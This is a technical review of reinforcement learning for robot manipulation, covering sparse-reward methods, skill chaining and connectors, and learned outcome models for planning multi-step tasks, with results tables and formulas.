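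Shen and colleagues report an average gain of about 19.8% in simulation over the best earlier method on each task. That figure matches the average over the ten simulated tasks on which their method came first. Including pushing, where it came slightly behind, lowers the average to about 18%. The gains varied widely between tasks. In grasping and carrying an object, success rose from 31% with the best earlier method to 57%, but in peg insertion it rose only from 43% to 44%.

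Shen and colleagues also tested the method on a real air hockey table, where a robot arm had to hit a moving puck to a chosen spot. All the policies were trained only in simulation. The new method hit 12 of 20 targets (60%), against 5 of 20 (25%) for the single-goal method of Liu and colleagues. Twenty shots per method is a small sample, but the difference is much larger than in simulation, where the success rates were 50% and 48% under matching conditions. Shen and colleagues attribute the larger difference to firmer and more consistent contact with the puck.

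The findings of 2024 and 2026 are compatible, because a robot can discover pushing and grasping before its first success and still be unreliable at them. The remedy makes the method less simple, because a person has to set the contact distance c and the system needs the positions of the gripper and the object separately.

Shen and colleagues also tried hindsight relabelling on four manipulation tasks. It never succeeded more than 2% of the time, even at pushing, which the Fetch arm had learned almost perfectly in 2017. The set-ups differ in many ways. In the 2017 pushing task, for example, the gripper started just above the table, in the middle of the square where the box appeared, so even clumsy movements would often have hit the box. Relabelling can only start to teach pushing once the box has moved.

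### Practising easier tasks on the way

Another approach is to give the robot more tasks to succeed at. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) calls its version Scheduled Auxiliary Control. Besides the main task, the robot has auxiliary tasks, such as touching an object, moving it or bringing it close to another object. Each task has its own success signal and policy. A scheduler chooses which policy controls the robot, and in simulation it did so twice per episode.

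All the policies learn from all the data, which again requires an off-policy algorithm. If the robot knocks a block while practising "touch", the policy for "move" can learn from the same record. Practising one task also helps the robot learn others. Once it has moved a block, its gripper is close to the block, which makes lifting much easier to discover.

Partial credit in a shaped reward has a similar purpose, but it changes what the robot is trained to maximise. In Scheduled Auxiliary Control, the policy for the main task learns only from the main reward, so a badly designed auxiliary task may waste practice but can't change what counts as doing the main task well.

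In simulation, a robot learned to stack one block on another in about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or 180,000 episodes in total. At 18 seconds each, that is about 37 days of movement. DDPG without the auxiliary tasks never learned to stack them. The hardest task was to put two blocks into a box with a lid, with a reward only once both were inside. The robot learned to put in only one block when a scheduler chose tasks at random, but it put in both when the scheduler learned which tasks tended to lead to the main reward.

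Riedmiller and colleagues also trained a physical arm from scratch. It learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or ten hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 tests. They had to simplify the problem first, because their simulations suggested that the original would take several days of non-stop practice. In the simplified version, the policy controlled the movement of the hand and fingers with four numbers instead of setting the speeds of nine joints. It also had auxiliary rewards for opening the fingers, closing them and being near the block.

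Someone has to think of the auxiliary tasks and write a test for each. Kilinc and colleagues avoid this. In a simulator, they first train a policy that moves an object, such as a block, to its target directly, which is much easier than learning to move it with an arm. The robot then earns extra reward for moving the block the way this policy did. This needs no human demonstration, but the extra reward is a form of shaping.

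### One policy sets goals for another

In asymmetric self-play, one policy sets tasks for another. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) call the two policies Alice and Bob in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*. Alice moves the objects around, and their final state becomes the goal. The simulator then resets the objects, and Bob has to reach that goal from the same starting state. Bob gets a reward for succeeding, and Alice gets one when Bob fails.

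As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder goals to keep earning rewards, so the difficulty rises without anyone planning it. Every goal is also achievable, because Alice has just achieved it. Bob can learn from a failure by copying Alice's actions, with the state Alice reached as the goal. Alice is also a learning policy, so no person or hand-written controller has to provide these demonstrations. A single policy trained this way could set a table, stack blocks and solve simple puzzles without having trained on those tasks.

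Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation*, used the same game to produce reusable skills. They gave Bob a policy made up of four parts, called primitives. Each primitive looks at the state, but not the goal, and proposes a range of actions. A separate network, the orchestrator, looks at both and sets a weight for each primitive:

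π(a | s, g) ∝ π₁(a | s)^w₁ × π₂(a | s)^w₂ × π₃(a | s)^w₃ × π₄(a | s)^w₄

The result is an average of the four proposals, weighted towards the more precise ones. After self-play, Jansonnie and colleagues froze the primitives and trained a new orchestrator for each of six tasks, all of which involved moving an object to within five centimetres of a target. They compared this with reusing Bob's policy unchanged and with training a new policy from scratch using hindsight relabelling.

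| Task in simulation | Frozen primitives, new orchestrator | Bob's policy unchanged | From scratch with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger work area | 83% | 94% | 58% |
| Target always in the air | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| Pushing with the gripper shut | 52% | 2% | 85% |
| Sphere instead of a cube | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Wall between start and target | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Target inside an open box | 98% | 27% | 36% |

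The primitives helped most when an obstacle was in the way. They hindered pushing with a closed gripper because they had specialised in grasping. Without relabelling, policies trained from scratch succeeded at most 4% of the time on any task, which confirms that relabelling accounted for most of the success in the last column.

Jansonnie and colleagues also used relabelling to solve the task with targets in the air. In 2017, relabelling had failed at this task without a recorded grasp. They used a different algorithm, but their targets were also easier. The targets filled a 35-centimetre cube resting on the table, so at least one in seven was low enough for a block on the table to count as a success. In 2017, every target was at least ten centimetres above the table.

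On a real Franka arm, the policy for the larger work area succeeded in 83% of 103 trials, and the policy for the wall succeeded in 59% of 36. Each new task required a new orchestrator and more practice in simulation, so this is not yet zero-shot composition. The primitives also do not form a skill library like AlphaNPI-X's, because they have no names or success tests that a planner could use.

### Starting in the middle

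An untrained robot will almost never complete a multi-stage task from the beginning, but it has a much better chance if it starts with only the last stage left. Once it has learned that stage, it can learn the one before by trying to reach a state from which it already succeeds.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea on a large scale with a system called OmniReset. The user specifies the object to move, the goal states and the robot's workspace. OmniReset then generates four kinds of starting state.

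- In reaching states, the object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the work area.
- In near-object states, the object lies on the table with the gripper close to a point where it could grasp it.
- In grasped states, the gripper already holds the object in the air.
- In near-goal states, the object is almost in place, for example a peg partly inside its hole, with the gripper next to it.

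A program calculates 1,000 feasible grasps for each object. The simulator creates near-goal states by putting the object in its final position and knocking it loose with small random forces. Training draws equally from all four kinds of starting state throughout, with no set order. Even so, the robot first learns to succeed from near-goal states, and success then spreads back to the others.

The simulated tasks included inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and sliding a drawer into a cabinet. With a wide range of starting positions, OmniReset did far better than three methods that each had 100 successful demonstrations. It also learned behaviour that a designer might not have chosen. In the drawer task, the robot flipped the drawer over repeatedly and then pushed it in, without grasping it firmly.

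This policy needs the exact positions of the objects as input. For the real robot, Yin and colleagues used 80,000 simulated runs to train a second policy that imitates the first but uses camera images instead.

| Success rate | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera images, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
| Camera images, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |
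| Camera images, real robot, first try | 22% | 44% | 6% |

A policy trained directly on 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task. OmniReset did much better on the real robot, in large part because it kept trying after mistakes. With the peg, it usually dropped or missed something and then tried again, which it could do because it had practised from so many states. It did badly with the drawer because flipping it requires precise movements, which were spoiled by small differences between the simulated and the real arm. The peg policy did better on the real robot than in simulation, so the simulated tests were probably harder in some way.

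OmniReset rewards progress as well as success. Its reward gives 1 for success, up to 0.1 for having the object near its goal, and up to 0.1 for having the gripper near the object, with penalties for jerky or unsafe movements. Yin and colleagues use the same reward for every task and found that moderate changes to the weights made little difference. They credit the range of starting states for the results. They may well be right, but the reward is still shaped, and the shaping is not the potential-based kind that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

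### Starting from one demonstration

A demonstration can also supply the starting states. The method in *FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) rewards only success but uses a single demonstration of each task. The robot starts practising near the end of the demonstration. Each time it succeeds reliably, the starting point moves four steps earlier, until it reaches the beginning. The robot then practises from other starting positions, with extra attention to those close to the demonstrated one.

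FlashRFCL reached an average success rate of nearly 100% on 14 simulated tasks within an hour, with 1,024 copies of the simulator running in parallel. The tasks included stacking cubes, inserting a peg and having a humanoid robot put an apple in a bowl. Earlier methods were slower and needed more demonstrations.

Choi and colleagues then removed the actions from the demonstration and kept only the states. Performance dropped only slightly, so the robot was using the demonstration mainly as a series of starting states, not as actions to copy. OmniReset also generates starting states, using its grasp calculator and near-goal states. The recorded grasp from 2017 can likewise be seen as a demonstration one state long. The difference between methods with and without demonstrations can therefore be smaller than it appears. FlashRFCL uses a demonstration, but its success signal is purer than that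 of OmniReset, which uses none.

### What the robot gets besides the reward

None of these methods works from a success signal and nothing else.

| Method | Reward for the task | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Success only | Goals defined as object positions; a recorded grasp for lifting |
| Auxiliary tasks (Riedmiller and colleagues) | Success only | Hand-written tests for the easier tasks |
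| Self-play (Jansonnie and colleagues) | Success only | Limits on where goals may lie; a simulator that can restore the starting state |
| Single-goal contrastive learning (Liu and colleagues) | None | An observation of the finished task |
| Contrastive learning with extra weight on contact (Shen and colleagues) | None | A contact distance; separate positions for gripper and object |
| OmniReset (Yin and colleagues) | Success, distance and reaching | Goal states; calculated grasps; starts from any state |
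| FlashRFCL (Choi and colleagues) | Success only | States from one demonstration; starts from any state |

The definition of a goal determines what the robot learns, which is easy to overlook. Andrychowicz and colleagues defined a goal as the position of the box, so the robot was rewarded for where the box ended up, regardless of the gripper's final position. If they had used the gripper's position instead, relabelling would have worked just as well, but the robot would have learned to position its gripper precisely rather than to move the box. The right choice is obvious for a library of block-moving skills, but it is hard to say which few numbers describe success at folding a shirt or wiping a table.

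Most of these systems are also given the position of every object. Jansonnie and colleagues used a motion-capture system to track the object in their real-world tests. In OmniReset, success with the peg in simulation fell from 95% to 55% when the policy had to rely on cameras. But Riedmiller and colleagues also trained their robot in simulation to stack blocks from two camera views, and it learned the same behaviour, though more slowly.

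Starting states are the hardest form of help to provide outside a simulator. A simulator can place a peg halfway into a hole, with the gripper around it, thousands of times a second. With a physical robot, a person or another robot would have to set up each start, and Choi and colleagues say this restricts their method to simulation. Of the seven systems in the table, only the one with auxiliary tasks learned a skill on a physical robot, which practiced lifting a single block for ten hours.

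## What lets one skill follow another

The second premise is that each skill works from the states in which the other skills end. Researchers usually describe transitions between skills in terms of options, the units of behaviour that Sutton and colleagues defined in 1999.

### Where a skill starts and stops

An option has three parts:

o = (I, π, β)

The initiation set I contains the states in which the robot may start the option. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. "Stack" can follow "move" if "move" stops in a state that belongs to the initiation set of "stack". More generally, β can also depend on what has happened since the option began. AlphaNPI-X's atomic skills need such a β because they stop after 50 steps, wherever the block is.

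A goal-conditioned policy supplies only an option's policy, π, not where to start or when to stop. Adding a start test and a stopping rule for each goal turns it into a family of options. A hand-coded motion primitive, such as "lower the gripper, close it, lift", can also be a complete option, and differs from a learned one only in that an engineer wrote the policy.

Some methods discover behaviours by rewarding each one for visiting states that the others do not. A robot trained this way might learn separate behaviours for sweeping its arm to the left, turning its wrist and tapping the table. These methods don't specify what each behaviour achieves, so a system that combines the behaviours has no postconditions to plan with.

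### What the tests have to guarantee

A precondition tests whether a state belongs to the initiation set. A postcondition tests whether the skill succeeded, which differs from β because a skill may stop without succeeding. In *Composable Interaction Primitives*, Abbatematteo, Rosen and colleagues therefore use two stopping tests for skills such as opening a drawer. One detects success, such as the drawer being open far enough. The other detects failure, such as a lost grip or a joint close to its limit.

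A composer can join two skills without running them when the postcondition of the first guarantees the precondition of the second. Suppose the robot in the four-block task has put block 1 on block 2 and must now put block 3 on block 1, which requires that nothing is on block 1. The postcondition of the skill it just used also requires the other blocks to be where they were, so block 1 must still be clear if it was clear before. Without this requirement, the composer could not rule out that another block had landed on block 1.

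A precondition that is too strict rules out sequences that would have worked, while one that is too loose lets the robot start a skill from states in which it fails. A precondition that describes only the objects is likely to be too loose. *SPIN* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that slides a thin card to the edge of a table and then picks it up. The slide ends with the gripper closed and on top of the card, but the grasp has to begin with the gripper open and beside it, so the grasp can't start even though the card is in the right place. *LodeStar* (2025), which describes a system for teaching long tasks from human demonstrations, calls it a "hand-off" failure when a skill ends outside the range of states the next skill can handle.

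### How failures add up

The chance that a sequence of n skills succeeds is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a skill succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If every skill works 90% of the time regardless of what came before, and the robot never retries, three in a row succeed 73% of the time and ten in a row 35%. To complete ten skills 90% of the time, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

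These figures can be much too high or much too low, depending on why skills fail and what the robot does next.

| Assumption | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 90% each, independent, no retries | 73% | 35% |
| 90% for the opening skill, 70% for later ones because they start from untidy states | 44% | 4% |
| A single fault, present in 10% of runs, causes all failures | 90% | 90% |
| 90% each, with one retry after any failure | 97% | 90% |
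| The same, but half of all failures are beyond repair | 84% | 57% |

A single fault, such as a badly calibrated camera, ruins the whole run, but a run without it may go perfectly however long it is. In that case, multiplying the skills' success rates underestimates the chance that the whole sequence succeeds. Multiplying overestimates that chance if the 90% was measured from tidy starting states, as it often is when researchers test a skill on its own.

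Retrying helps most, as it did for the peg policy of Yin and colleagues. But the robot needs a reliable postcondition to detect the failure, and the failure must leave the world in a state from which the skill can start again, which is usually true when a block topples next to the stack but not when a card falls on the floor.

### Training the ends to meet

One remedy is to learn the skills backwards from the goal. *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining* (Konidaris and Barto, 2009) introduced this approach. The robot first learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby. A classifier then learns which states the skill succeeds from, and those states become the skill's initiation set. The robot learns a second skill that reaches any state in that set, and this repeats until the chain reaches the start of the task. Each skill therefore learns to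 end where the one that follows it can start. In Pinball, a simulated game in which the learner steers a ball around obstacles, skill chaining could do better than learning a single policy. In 2020 Bagaria and Konidaris introduced deep skill chaining, which uses neural networks to extend the method to larger state spaces.

The skills in a chain serve one goal, which is a drawback for a skill library. A skill that has learned to end where "insert the peg" begins may end in the wrong place for "hand over the peg". AlphaNPI-X's 20 atomic skills form 400 ordered pairs, counting repeats, and training a separate ending for each pair would defeat much of the purpose of a library.

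Other methods take an existing sequence of skills and train them further until they fit together. The obvious way is to train each skill from the states where the previous one stopped, and AlphaNPI-X similarly continues training from the last end state. But a skill that starts from more varied states may also end in more varied states, and the next skill then has to work from an even wider range.

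*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) narrows the range of states in which a skill ends. In this method, designed with furniture assembly in mind, a neural network learns to distinguish between states from which the next skill succeeds and other states along the robot's path. The system adds the network's output to the reward of the preceding skill. When two endings both count as success, the robot learns to favour the one that better suits the next skill. Potential-based shaping could not create this preference, because it does not change which policy is best.

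Fitting each skill to the next one may still not be enough. According to *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023), small variations can build up along the chain until a later skill fails. Its method uses a value function to steer each skill towards end states from which all the remaining skills are likely to succeed. Suppose a robot can put down a needle in two ways. The first gives the next skill a 95% chance of success but the skill after that only 60%, and the second gives each skill a 90% chance. A robot that looks only one skill ahead would choose the first way, which completes both skills 57% of the time, over the second, which completes them 81% of the time.

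According to *LodeStar*, most methods for joining skills need extensive interaction, annotated demonstrations or a lot of computation. Training skills on one sequence also doesn't guarantee that they will work together in a different order.

### Skills with a standard connection

Abbatematteo and colleagues give every skill the same kind of beginning and end, so that skills don't have to be fitted to one another. To open a drawer, a robot moves through free space, takes hold of the handle, pulls, lets go and moves away. Only the pull and the choice of grasp need much learning for each new task. A motion planner, a program that computes collision-free paths for the arm, can handle the approach and the withdrawal. To join two skills, the planner computes a path from where the robot released one object to where it will grasp the next.

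The robot still has to learn which grasps are worth starting from. It tracks how often each candidate grasp succeeds and favours those that succeed often, but it also tries grasps it has rarely used.

Abbatematteo and colleagues added one component at a time on four simulated tasks (opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a knob and lifting a lever). A policy that had to learn the whole movement, including the reach, learned nothing useful. Starting it at a grasp made learning possible, and adding safety limits on force and joint movement greatly reduced how often a joint moved too far. With learned grasp selection as well, average success reached at least 80% within hundreds of episodes. All versions used a potential-based shaped reward.

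There is less evidence on joining skills. A real KUKA arm learned to open a cabinet door and to pull out a drawer, then did one after the other without having practised the sequence. An expert chose the order, and the arm had three to five demonstrations of each skill to learn from. Abbatematteo and colleagues give no success rate for the sequence.

A motion planner can bring the gripper to the right place, but it can't undo what the last skill did to the objects. If an open cabinet door blocks the drawer, no path for the arm will help, and the composer has to choose a different order or add a skill that closes the door. The design also covers only skills in which the robot holds something throughout.

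More recent work applies the same idea to skills that nobody designed to fit together. *Beyond Task and Motion Planning* (Hedegaard, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Composable Interaction Primitives to include such skills in a robot's plans. *MOSAIC* (Mishani, Shaoul and Likhachev, 2025) uses a physics simulator to estimate what each skill will do. Its planner first looks for "islands of competence", regions where a skill works well, then joins them with separate connecting skills.

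### Skill-RRT and its connectors

Motion planning is harder when there is little free space and a slight touch can move the object. Jung and colleagues studied such cases in three tasks that each combine a grasping skill with skills that push, slide or topple an object without grasping it.

- In the card task, a thin card lies flat on a small table, where the gripper can't pick it up. The robot slides it until part of it sticks out over the edge, grasps that part, turns the card over and slides it to its target.
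- In the bookshelf task, a book stands between other books on an upper shelf. The robot tips it to make room for a grasp, places it at the front of a lower shelf that is too cramped for the gripper, and pushes it in.
- In the kitchen task, a cup lies in a sink. The robot moves it into a position where it can grasp it, lifts it into a cupboard and turns it until the handle points the right way.

The Skill-RRT planner adapts the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which LaValle introduced in 1998. An RRT explores a large space by growing branches towards randomly chosen points. In Skill-RRT, each node of the tree is a simulated state of the robot and the object.

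1. The planner picks a random skill and a target pose (position and orientation) for the object. The target is usually random but sometimes the final goal.
2. It looks for the state in the tree whose object pose is closest to the target and from which the skill is applicable.
3. It moves the simulated robot to where the skill has to start, and then runs the skill.
4. If the object ends up close enough to the target, the planner adds the new state to the tree. It stops when some branch reaches the goal.

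The preconditions in step 2 concern the object and its target, not the current position of the arm. Sliding the card requires the same side to face up before and after. Grasping requires at least one grasp that the arm can reach at both the object's current pose and its target pose.

A connector moves the arm in step 3. It is a goal-conditioned policy that breaks contact with the object and brings the gripper to the next skill's starting position while disturbing the object as little as possible. Each skill has one connector, which is used whichever skill came before, so twenty skills would need 20 connectors instead of 400.

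To train the connectors, Jung and colleagues needed examples of the joins that occur in successful plans, but the planner could not produce complete plans without connectors. They therefore used Lazy Skill-RRT, which runs the same search except that in step 3 the simulator teleports the arm to the required position and leaves the object where it was. Every teleport in a successful plan marks a join that needs a connector. The system records the state before the teleport, the arm's position after it and the skill that followed, then trains the connectors on these records. The reward is shaped, with credit for approaching the required position, a penalty for moving the object and a bonus for success.

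Jung and colleagues then compared the connectors with a standard motion planner on 100 simulated joins of each kind.

| Join | Connector | Motion planner |
|---|---|---|
| Card, from sliding to grasping | 91% | 80% |
| Card, from grasping to sliding | 88% | 86% |
| Book, from toppling or pushing to grasping | 99% | 55% |
| Book, from grasping to toppling or pushing | 94% | 61% |
| Cup, from pushing to grasping | 90% | 0% |
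| Cup, from grasping to pushing | 78% | 81% |

In the sink, the motion planner never found a path to a grasp, because almost every movement it checked ended in a collision. In other cases it found a path, but the arm strayed slightly from it and knocked the card off the table, or the object shifted after the gripper let go. Composable Interaction Primitives assumes that a planner can handle everything between two contacts. These failures suggest that the assumption is sound in open space but unsafe in cramped places. Two of the six differences, both for joins that begin with the gripper holding the object, are too small to show which method is better.

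### From working plans to a working robot

Good connectors did not make the full tasks easy. Jung and colleagues tested several systems on 100 problems per task in simulation.

| System | Card | Bookshelf | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one policy learned from scratch | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPLE, reinforcement learning that chooses among the skills | 0% | 78% | 0% |
| Skill-RRT, replaying the first plan found | 39% | 66% | 64% |
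| SPIN, one policy trained on many Skill-RRT plans | 95% | 93% | 98% |

MAPLE had the same skills and connectors as Skill-RRT. It learned to slide the card to the edge but then avoided grasping it, because the card might fall. The robot can grasp the card without dropping it only in a narrow strip near the edge, and MAPLE's exploration didn't find that strip. A connector can make a join possible, but the composer still has to find object poses at which the join works.

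Skill-RRT found such poses, but many of its plans were fragile. Jung and colleagues replayed each plan 400 times in simulation with small random changes to positions, forces, friction and mass. They discarded 13,403 card plans to collect 500 that succeeded in more than 90% of replays, which took almost 14 days of computing. The 500 plans they kept tended to leave the card slightly further from the edge, where the robot could still grasp it but it was less likely to fall.

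They then trained a neural network to imitate successful replays of the surviving plans. The resulting policy could react when something went wrong, and it needed about three seconds of computing per attempt, compared with 79 to 121 seconds for the planner. In a separate ablation, training the same kind of policy on strictly filtered plans instead of unfiltered ones raised its success rate from 79% to 94% on card problems and from 86% to 98% on kitchen problems, but only from 95% to 96% on bookshelf problems. The main results show a ten-point gain on bookshelf problems too, but their "without filtering" figures match the ablation's figures for a mild filter, which did worse on those problems than no filter.

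The policies were trained entirely in simulation and succeeded on a real Franka arm in 17 of 20 card trials, 18 of 20 bookshelf trials and 16 of 20 kitchen trials. Five of the nine failures came from unexpected contact while the robot was moving an object without grasping it, two from excessive force and two from the object hitting its surroundings. Jung and colleagues attribute none of the failures to the movement between skills.

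The real-world results support the second premise less directly than they seem to, because the final policy issues motor commands itself instead of calling separate skills. The trials show that chained skills can generate good training examples without human demonstrations. The relevant figures for a robot that runs one skill after another are Skill-RRT's 39% to 66% in simulation. The final policy handles new starting and target poses, but a different object shape or a new kind of task would need new plans and more training.

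Jung and colleagues also supplied much of the system by hand. They chose the skills for each task, wrote the preconditions, defined the regions where an object could rest and specified how to generate candidate grasps. They trained both the skills and the connectors with shaped rewards, in a simulator containing exact copies of the real objects and furniture. On the real robot, several depth cameras and an existing pose estimator tracked the object. To improve the grip, they put rubber on the gripper's fingers, sandpaper on the book and foam board in the cup's handle. The robot learned how to move during each skill and how to get from one skill to the next. The connectors work only if the object is nearly still when a skill ends, which rules out throwing and batting.

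## Predicting where a skill will lead

The third premise is that an outcome model can predict the results of skills well enough to plan with. Such a model is a function f that turns a state s and a skill o into an end state s′:

s′ = f(s, o)

If a skill's outcome is uncertain, the model either gives a probability for each possible end state or samples end states. To predict where a sequence of skills will lead, the composer uses each predicted state as the starting point of the next skill. AlphaNPI-X plans with a model of this kind, called a self-behavioural model.

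Many widely used systems instead predict the result of one motor command at a time and build each prediction on the last, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026). For ten skills of 50 steps each, that takes 500 predictions instead of ten, one per skill. Suppose every prediction is off by one millimetre. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 500 millimetres over 500 predictions and 10 millimetres over ten. If they point forwards or backwards at random, the typical totals are about 22 and 3 millimetres.

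This comparison makes the outcome model look better than it is, because two seconds of movement are harder to predict than a twenty-fifth of a second. But a good skill makes its outcome easier to predict. A skill that moves a block to a target should leave the block near the target wherever it started, even if the path varies. Liang, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Task Planning with Learned Skill Effect Models for Lifelong Robotic Manipulation*, describe such a skill as a funnel and argue that it makes the model easier to learn.

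### Option models

Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, showed how to combine outcome models into larger ones. They describe each option with a table P, which has a row for every state where the option can start and a column for every state where it can end. Each entry is the probability of that ending, discounted by γ for every step the option takes. A list R gives the reward that the robot can expect along the way. For one option followed by another, the combined model is

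P = P₁P₂ and R = R₁ + P₁R₂

Suppose "move" leaves a block in the middle of a zone 90% of the time and at its edge 10% of the time. If "stack" then succeeds 80% of the time from the middle and 30% from the edge, multiplying the two models gives a success rate of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% for the pair, ignoring the discount. The product is another option model, so the planner can combine it again.

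Silver and Ciosek demonstrated the benefit on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 12 discs, the solution takes 4,095 moves. Planning with single moves took 4,096 rounds of calculation, but an algorithm that kept building larger option models out of smaller ones took 13. Each extra disc doubled the number of rounds for single-move planning and added just one round for the algorithm that combined models. Combining models requires more work per update, but the difference in growth is still very large. The method also worked when moves were unreliable. When 40% of moves went wrong at random, eight discs took 54 rounds instead of 763.

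This algorithm needs the exact rules of the puzzle and a table with a row for each of the puzzle's 531,441 arrangements. Silver and Ciosek also supplied the subgoals, such as having a certain disc on a certain peg. A table can't list every state of a robot arm described by 70 continuous numbers, so the robot has to estimate outcomes another way.

### Learning what a skill does

Liang and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks, one for each skill, which they call skill effect models. Each network takes the positions of the objects and the skill's parameters, such as where to put a block. It predicts how far every object will move and the skill's cost, which is mainly the distance the gripper travels.

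The simulated Franka arm had four skills: picking up and placing a block, carrying blocks on a tray to a bin, sweeping blocks from the tray into the bin, and tilting the bin so that blocks slide to its far side. Engineers wrote all four skills and their preconditions by hand, so only the outcome models were learned.

Liang and colleagues first trained the networks on single skills run from the tasks' starting states. A plan soon leads to states that look quite different, such as a table with half its blocks swept away, so they used the early networks to plan, ran some of the planned sequences in the simulator, and added the results to the training data. Repeating this gave a higher success rate, with less data, than training on random sequences of skills.

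The composer was a search that extended the most promising sequence first, judging by its cost so far and how far the blocks still had to move. With the learned models, it took about one second to plan how to move all the blocks into the bin, or to the far side of the bin. With a simulator instead of the models, planning took 13 minutes for the first task and 29 minutes for the second. The models also worked on tasks that involved only the red blocks, although every training task had involved all the blocks.

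Liang and colleagues then tested plans for the red blocks on a real arm, with ten trials for each library of skills.

| Skills available | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 10 of 10 | 6.68 |
| Also carrying on the tray | 9 of 10 | 3.90 |
| Also sweeping | 8 of 10 | 2.61 |

The larger libraries gave much more efficient plans. The drop in success could be chance, given ten trials each, but it may also have occurred because sweeping is harder to predict than placing. Where a swept block ends up depends on contact with the tray and with other blocks. The robot also planned only once, at the start, so it could not correct a wrong prediction.

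### Running the skill in a simulator

MOSAIC, a planner by Mishani and colleagues, predicts the outcome of a skill by running it in a physics simulator, so it needs no training data about outcomes and no hand-written preconditions. If a skill fails in the simulator, the planner leaves it out of the plan.

In tests of MOSAIC, a robot had to put a plate into a bin, but the plate lay flat on the table, where the gripper couldn't pick it up. The planner received only the goal and a library of general skills, including a learned pushing skill that could move an object up to 25 centimetres and succeeded only 70% of the time. It found a plan in which the robot pushed the plate to the edge of the table, grasped it from the side and carried it to the bin. In a more cluttered scene, the plan also had the robot move a can out of the way first. When a skill's outcome is random, the planner can simulate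 it several times and estimate its risk from the share of failures.

Simulating every candidate is slow. In *Lazy-MOSAIC*, Krishnakumar, Mishani and colleagues (2026) found that simulation took up more than 80% of MOSAIC's planning time, much of it on skills that never became part of the plan. They added a learned model that predicts a skill's outcome in less than a millisecond. The planner uses this model to propose possible routes to the goal, then simulates the skills on the most promising route one at a time. If a skill ends somewhere unexpected, the planner keeps the simulated result, discards the predictions that no longer fit, and looks for a new route.

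The final plan contains only skills that worked in the simulator, so a poor learned model makes planning slower but can't put an untested skill into the plan. On tasks retrieving objects from cluttered shelves, Lazy-MOSAIC planned faster than the methods it was compared with, used fewer simulations, and succeeded at least as often in every setting. However, a skill that worked in the simulator can still fail in the real world, for example when a push misses because the simulated friction was wrong.

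### Policies without a fixed end

These models predict the state in which a skill stops. A goal-conditioned policy has no stopping rule, so "the state after the skill" is undefined. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, get around this by imagining that the policy stops at a random moment. After every step, it stops with probability 1 − γ. The probability that it stops in some set of states X, such as all the states with a cube on its target, is

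m(X | s, a) = (1 − γ) [Pr(s₁ in X) + γ Pr(s₂ in X) + γ² Pr(s₃ in X) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the states one, two and three steps after the robot takes action a in state s. This distribution is the policy's successor measure. With γ = 0.99, the policy runs for 100 steps on average. The value of an action then follows from a single random future state S:

Q(s, a) = E[r(S)] / (1 − γ)

Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates a closely related quantity, but it only scores goals it is given. Farebrother and colleagues instead train a "jumpy" world model that generates examples of future states. The model turns random noise into a plausible state through a series of small adjustments, using 20 during planning.

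The model learns from recorded steps using a version of the Bellman recursion. With probability 1 − γ, the imagined run stops after one step, so the training target is the recorded next state. Otherwise the run continues, and the target is the model's prediction from that next state. The recorded steps don't have to come from the policy being predicted. One network covers every policy and time scale because it takes the policy's goal and the discount as inputs.

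### Switching from one policy to the next

In CompPlan, Farebrother and colleagues' system, a plan is a list of subgoals z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, each with a policy that tries to reach it. While the robot follows policy k, it switches to the next one with probability α_k at every step. It follows the last policy until the end. Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues introduced this geometric switching in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022), using the same switching probability throughout, and tested it on sequences of two policies. Farebrother and colleagues let the probability vary between policies and used sequences of up to 24.

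The robot stays with policy k for another step only if the run neither ends nor switches, which has probability

β_k = γ(1 − α_k)

The chance that the whole run ends while policy k is in control is its weight:

w_k = (1 − γ)/(1 − β_k) × (γ − β₁)/(1 − β₁) × … × (γ − β_{k−1})/(1 − β_{k−1})

The first fraction is the chance that a run ends at policy k once it gets there. Each other fraction is the chance of getting past an earlier policy. The weights always add up to 1.

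With two policies, γ = 0.99 and a switching probability of 0.02, β₁ = 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. At every step under the first policy, the run ends with probability 0.01 and switches to the second policy with probability 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. The first weight is therefore 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34, and the second is 0.0198/0.0298, or about 0.66. The second weight needs no further factor because the last policy never switches.

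To evaluate the plan, the model draws a state S₁ from the first policy's successor measure with discount β₁. From S₁ it draws S₂ for the second policy, and so on. The estimated value is

Q = [w₁r(S₁) + w₂r(S₂) + … + wₙr(Sₙ)] / (1 − γ)

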